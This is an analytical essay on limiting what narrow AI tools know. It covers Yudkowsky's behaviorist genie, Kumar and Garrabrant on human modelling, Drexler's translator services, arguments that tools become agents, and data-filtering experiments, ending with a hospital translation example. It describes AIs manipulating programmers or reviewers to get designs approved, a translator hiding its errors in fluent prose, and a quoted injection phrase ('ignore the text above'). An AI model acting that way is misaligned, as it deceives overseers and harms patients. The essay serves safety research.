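Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal limits what an AI knows about only one subject, minds. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes an AI "averted from modeling minds in more detail than some whitelisted class of models". A genie, in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's terminology, is an AI that carries out limited tasks for its user. This one could know a great deal about materials and machines, but it would have only crude, approved models of people and other AIs. That would make it harder for the AI to manipulate its programmers or improve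 itself, and less likely that it would simulate a person in enough detail for the simulation to suffer.

The entry calls this "a very severe restriction", partly because the genie couldn't help work out what people value. Its designers would also need to detect every attempt to model a person, including indirect ones, such as modelling an object that people have affected. That might be feasible for a system that designs alloys, but in a system that processes ordinary prose, nearly every sentence would trigger the detector.

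An anonymous commenter on the entry doubts that anyone would accept such a "massive efficacy hit" for safety, and adds that an AI that becomes dangerous when it thinks about people probably has a deeper fault that will cause trouble some other way. The second objection seems too quick, because engineers often add barriers against faults they haven't found, and a system that can't predict its operators has fewer ways to exploit such a fault.

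### Why leave out people?

In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), the AI safety researchers Kumar and Garrabrant give fuller reasons for avoiding models of people. They imagine an AI that designs a city's transport system. The AI's designers test it on invented cities, and the results look sensible. How much that should reassure them depends on whether the AI has a model of the people who judge its work.

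Suppose half of the designs the AI might produce are good, and reviewers approve 90% of those. If the AI has no model of the reviewers, the reviewers might approve only 10% of the bad designs, so an approved design has a 90% chance of being good. If the AI has learned what reviewers like, they might approve 80% of the bad designs, and the chance falls to 53%. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to studying past exam papers, which may raise a student's mark but makes it a less reliable measure of how well the student knows the subject.

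They also worry about programming errors that reverse an AI's goal. A puzzle-solving AI with such an error would fail at puzzles, but an AI whose goal is based on human preferences would pursue what people most want to avoid. They also warn that a system that predicts people needs little alteration to exploit those predictions: "Human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space." They think a system that models people might develop parts that behave like agents, but that this raises the risk only slightly.

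Kumar and Garrabrant admit that it is hard to keep an AI from modeling people. The designer of a transport system, for example, needs to know something about its passengers. Even abstract puzzles contain some information about the people who set them. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that an AI trained in a computer-generated world would be less likely to model people than one trained on human text and video.

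A language model is close to the worst case for keeping out models of people, because every text in its training data has an author and most were written for a reader. Andreas's small network inferred which kind of author was writing an invented encyclopedia article, and Karvonen's chess network estimated players' skill from their moves alone. If such faint traces of people are enough, developers can't keep models of people out by removing psychology textbooks from the training data.

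### Broad knowledge and a bounded job

Four years after his plan for empty learners, Drexler argued that some tools should know as much as possible. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes advanced AI as a collection of services, and its main example of a safe one is translation. Like Bar-Hillel, Drexler thinks good translation needs knowledge of the world, and he would welcome a translator with deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry. The job still has clear limits, because the translator receives one text, returns another and stops.

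Drexler argues that if developers train the translator for both quality and efficiency, they will "focus computation solely on the application of this knowledge to translation", because any computation spent on something else would be wasted. Developers don't need to define translation formally, because the training examples and the scoring determine the task.

His evidence came from Google's translation systems of the time. One network handled 12 language pairs with 278 million parameters, the same number Google had used for a single pair. The network represented sentences with the same meaning similarly across languages, and sentences with different meanings formed separate groups. It therefore had something like a language-independent representation of meaning, even though it only translated.

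This is good evidence that a bounded tool can contain broad knowledge. The argument from efficiency is less secure, because training removes a useless ability only if it takes up enough capacity to matter, and a large network may have plenty to spare. Drexler leaves open how many tasks resemble translation, and says the same knowledge in an autonomous corporation pursuing unlimited profit could create enormous risks.

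Drexler had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but by 2023 a single language model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He saw this as support for giving AI systems bounded jobs, since developers could adapt a general model to one job with a prompt or a little extra training. The models also showed that broad knowledge doesn't require goals. But it worried him that the same model could play a power-seeking AI on request, having learned the part from stories. He proposed giving models short, separate tasks with fixed inputs and a fixed set of permitted actions. Different models, or the same one with different prompts, would propose and criticise plans, and people would decide which to use.

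Most narrow language tools in 2026 are, at least in outline, general models that a company has given a narrow job. The Google network that Drexler described couldn't write a computer virus because nobody had trained it to do anything except translate. A general model set up as a translator may be able to write one, but a prompt, some extra training and the surrounding software keep it from doing so. If someone hides "ignore the text above and write a program" in a document, the model may follow those words as an instruction instead of translating them.

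### The pressure to turn tools into agents

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a more general case for tools in the early 2010s when he criticised the Singularity Institute, a research group that worried mainly about AI agents. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces his argument that Google Maps plans routes far better than he can but "does not have a 'utility' that it seeks to maximize". It scores the possible routes and displays the result, and the driver decides where to go. Karnofsky thought that much more capable AI could work the same way.

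Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that the people who build and use AI are under pressure to turn tools into agents. A tool that waits for a person to approve each step is slower than an agent, so a company that uses tools may lose to one that uses agents. An agent can also become more capable by choosing which data to collect and which calculations to run. Gwern adds that a tool isn't automatically safe. People can misuse a tool that works perfectly, and a question-answering system could steer its users towards easy questions or make the world simpler to predict, as in the example of the forecast that causes a bank run.

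*Tools want to become agents* makes a different argument, about tools that plan. Suppose a hospital asks a planning system for the cheapest way to reduce missed appointments. The system is itself one of the hospital's resources, and it may be the cheapest one. The best plan could then be to let the system phone patients and rearrange appointments itself, and a system without any ambition could recommend this if it accurately estimated its own usefulness.

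Gwern's prediction about the market has come true. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, points out that AI companies are deliberately building agents because customers want them. It also argues that training an AI to solve harder problems tends to make it more driven, whatever its developers intend.

A large market for agents doesn't mean that every tool has to become one. Agents are most useful where someone would otherwise have to act on each output, as in booking travel or repairing software. A finished translation needs no further action from the translator. The pressure to turn a translation tool into an agent comes through extra features, such as looking up a term online, emailing the author about an ambiguous sentence or publishing the result. Each feature is useful by itself but gives the system another way to affect the world.

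### How much ignorance can a fluent tool have?

If fluent language needs a world model, nobody can build a tool that writes well but contains almost no knowledge of the world. Developers could still leave out knowledge that few texts depend on, such as how to grow a particular virus, but not knowledge of objects, time or people. Yudkowsky's genie therefore couldn't be a fluent writer. Drexler's translator would still be possible, since he wanted it to have a world model. It wouldn't need to be an agent either, because having a world model doesn't give a system a goal.

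If language competence doesn't require world knowledge, a language tool can be built without it, but how much that limits the tool depends on the job. The BabyLM models learned grammar almost as well as people while doing little better than chance on basic facts. A network like that might be good enough to correct verb endings, but it would be a poor translator because it couldn't pick the meaning of a word that fits the situation.

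The evidence on coherence suggests that large models contain a patchwork of partial world models and shortcuts, which is a problem for both approaches. A translator might handle a thousand leaflets and then fail on one with slightly unusual wording. Its knowledge would also be uneven, so a wrong answer to one question about a forbidden subject wouldn't show that it knew nothing else about that subject. Limits on inputs and outputs avoid this problem, since software can block an email whatever the network represents, but they don't improve the translation.

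A model trained only on text can help people cause harm, even if Bender and Koller are right that text alone can't teach meaning. Even if the model's word "valve" doesn't refer to anything, the model can still write instructions for sabotaging a valve, and a reader who knows what a valve is can follow them.

### Removing knowledge before training

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested partial ignorance by training 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on data filtered to remove biology that could help someone make a weapon. Their stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, or 8% to 10% of all documents. A gentler version ran some of the suspicious documents through a classifier and kept those classified as harmless.

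O'Brien and colleagues tested what the models knew with a public test that gave four possible answers to each question. Always picking the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for guessing, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a second test that hid the options and scored each possible answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on this second test. Their scores for common sense, reading comprehension and general knowledge did not drop noticeably.

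The ignorance was also fairly durable, lasting through 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about the forbidden subject. Models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training withstood less than a tenth as much. O'Brien and colleagues point out that even 10,000 steps isn't much training for a determined attacker, although collecting suitable text may be expensive.

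O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the right summary. Another method, called circuit breaking, prevented this by disrupting the model's internal processing of text on the subject. But none of the defences worked when the researchers combined extra training with a summary in the prompt. A company that keeps control of its model could take advantage of a filtered model's ability to use supplied text. It could store the sensitive material in a separate database and let only trusted users' questions draw on it.

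In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered medical content from training data, as a harmless stand-in for something dangerous. They used a classifier to find the medical words and phrases inside each document, rather than deleting whole documents. An article about growing vegetables indoors might lose a passage about *E. coli* and keep everything else. In one version, the network received the medical tokens as input but wasn't trained to predict them. In another, a blank marker replaced them.

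They trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, did slightly worse in biology, and did as well as unfiltered models in other sciences and the humanities. With the blank markers, the largest model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Deleting whole documents had a much weaker effect, equivalent to training with about one thirtieth of the computing power.

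These models could often write grammatical prose about medicine, a subject they knew almost nothing about, though their answers tended to lose coherence. One replied that dry lips "can indeed be a symptom of various conditions, including cancer", which is grammatical and calm but badly misleading. Another said that bone cysts are a type of bacteria and then kept repeating the word "bacteria". A separate language model judged the answers to be at least ten times less correct than those of the unfiltered model, and roughly three to four times less relevant and coherent. Such fluency is a real danger for the user of a narrow tool, because the tool keeps answering even on subjects it doesn't know.

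Rathi and Radford found a partial remedy in training the models to refuse medical questions. The version with blank markers refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing ordinary questions more often. They suggest that, to refuse correctly, such a model only has to tell familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. But it was worse at telling neurology from infectious disease, so developers couldn't easily let it discuss one and not the other.

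Other work has tried to make a model's ignorance of a subject last longer or easier to produce. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) filtered out medical text and also trained the model not to predict it. A billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as it did after filtering alone. Stronger suppression also made the model somewhat worse at predicting other text, but the trade-off was better in larger models. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tries to confine a subject to a reserved set of parameters that developers can later delete, so one training run produces versions with and without the knowledge. The experiments covered Spanish and biology from Wikipedia, and measured only how well the models predicted text. According to the paper, the deleted knowledge will probably return when someone puts it in the prompt, as it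 does after filtering.

All these experiments removed topics with a recognisable vocabulary. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as writing abusive text. Knowledge of people is even more widespread than abuse, so filtering it out would leave little to train on.

### Keeping facts in a separate store

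Developers can move facts out of the network instead of deleting them. In 2021, DeepMind's RETRO looked up relevant passages in a database of two trillion tokens while it predicted text. It performed about as well as GPT-3 despite having one twenty-fifth as many parameters. RETRO's network still contained facts, however, because it had also learned from ordinary text and nothing restricted what it could memorise.

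In 2025, Linxi Zhao and colleagues at Cornell University went further by training a small model to look up specific facts instead of memorising them. When a training text gave someone's birthplace, for example, the model learned to send a query to a database, and training didn't reward it for predicting the birthplace. Its scores on factual tests were competitive with those of considerably larger models. Its developers could also remove a fact by deleting the database entry, without retraining the model.

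Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, described a more ambitious goal the same year. His "cognitive core" would be a model with a few billion parameters, designed to trade away as much encyclopedic knowledge as possible for greater ability. It couldn't state from memory when William the Conqueror's reign ended, but it would vaguely recognise the name and look up the date.

That vague recognition is still knowledge of the world. To look up the date, the core has to represent that William was a king, that reigns end and that books record when. On the octopus's island, a database could hold the names of who lives where, but the network would still need the layout to make sense of people's journeys. A cognitive core would lack many details and still have a world model, including a model of people.

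Storing facts separately from the language model makes a tool easier to correct and inspect, but it doesn't limit what the tool can do with new information. Leaving facts out of a model gives less protection as the model gets better at using facts supplied in its prompt.

### A translator of hospital leaflets

Suppose a hospital wants to translate its English leaflets into French. One leaflet tells patients to rest a foot on a stool, and another tells them to report blood in their stool. The first stool is a *tabouret* in French and the second is *selles*. This is Bar-Hillel's pen problem again, and the translator needs some knowledge of furniture and anatomy to solve it.

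It also needs to understand doses. A leaflet for 500-milligram paracetamol tablets might say to take two every four hours, but no more than eight in 24 hours. A patient who took two every four hours, day and night, would swallow twelve tablets, or six grams instead of the permitted four. The second instruction limits the first, so a translation that leaves out "no more than" could injure someone.

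Finally, the translator has to anticipate what patients misread. In Spanish, *once* means eleven, so if a label leaves the English word in "take once a day", a patient could read it as an instruction to take eleven a day. Patients who feel well may also stop taking their blood-pressure tablets, so the sentence that warns against this has to be especially clear. To anticipate these mistakes, the translator needs a model of what people believe and how they will react, which is what Kumar and Garrabrant would prefer to leave out.

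The translator doesn't need to know which company runs it or how anyone monitors it. It has no use for computer security, and it never has to plan beyond the end of the leaflet. Today's methods can enforce some of these limits much better than others:

| Knowledge or ability | Needed? | What developers can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Anatomy and everyday objects | Yes | Leave it in the network, because too many sentences depend on it |
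| Drug names and doses | Yes | Keep a current list in a separate store that pharmacists can check |
| What patients misread | Yes | Nothing removes more dangerous knowledge of people and leaves this |
| Computer security | No | Filter it out before training, though a prompt can bring it back |
| Its own deployment | No | Filter out texts about AI systems and keep the details out of the prompt |
| Long plans | No | Withhold memory and tools, because filtering can't isolate planning |

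Computer security is probably the easiest subject to remove, since it has its own vocabulary and leaflets rarely mention it. But the filter still has to use context. Rathi and Radford note that "virus" can be a medical or a computing term, and a filter that ignored the difference would delete text about flu that the translator needs.

A narrow language tool could still learn something about its own deployment. If it received only leaflets, it could infer that it works for a hospital. Drexler's rule of restarting from the same state for every task would at least stop it from combining clues from different leaflets.

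Planning is still harder to remove, because people make plans in most stories and in many leaflets. A guide to preparing for surgery may tell patients what to do two weeks before, the day before and on the morning of the operation. The system has to keep track of that plan to translate the guide correctly. Developers can only deny the system opportunities to carry out plans of its own.

If developers train a translation system to produce translations that patients rate highly, it may learn to write smooth, friendly sentences that hide its mistakes, since patients can't compare them with the English. Ratings from pharmacists who read both languages would be a better target, though pharmacists can also miss an error in fluent prose.

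The hospital would probably buy a general model rather than train one from scratch. It would then be too late to filter the training data, so the model would contain information about computer security. The hospital could still start a new session for each leaflet and give the model no access to email or the web. A separate program could check that every number in the English also appears in the translation. That would catch a missing eight but not a missing "no more than", so a pharmacist would have to read the leaflet before a patient does.
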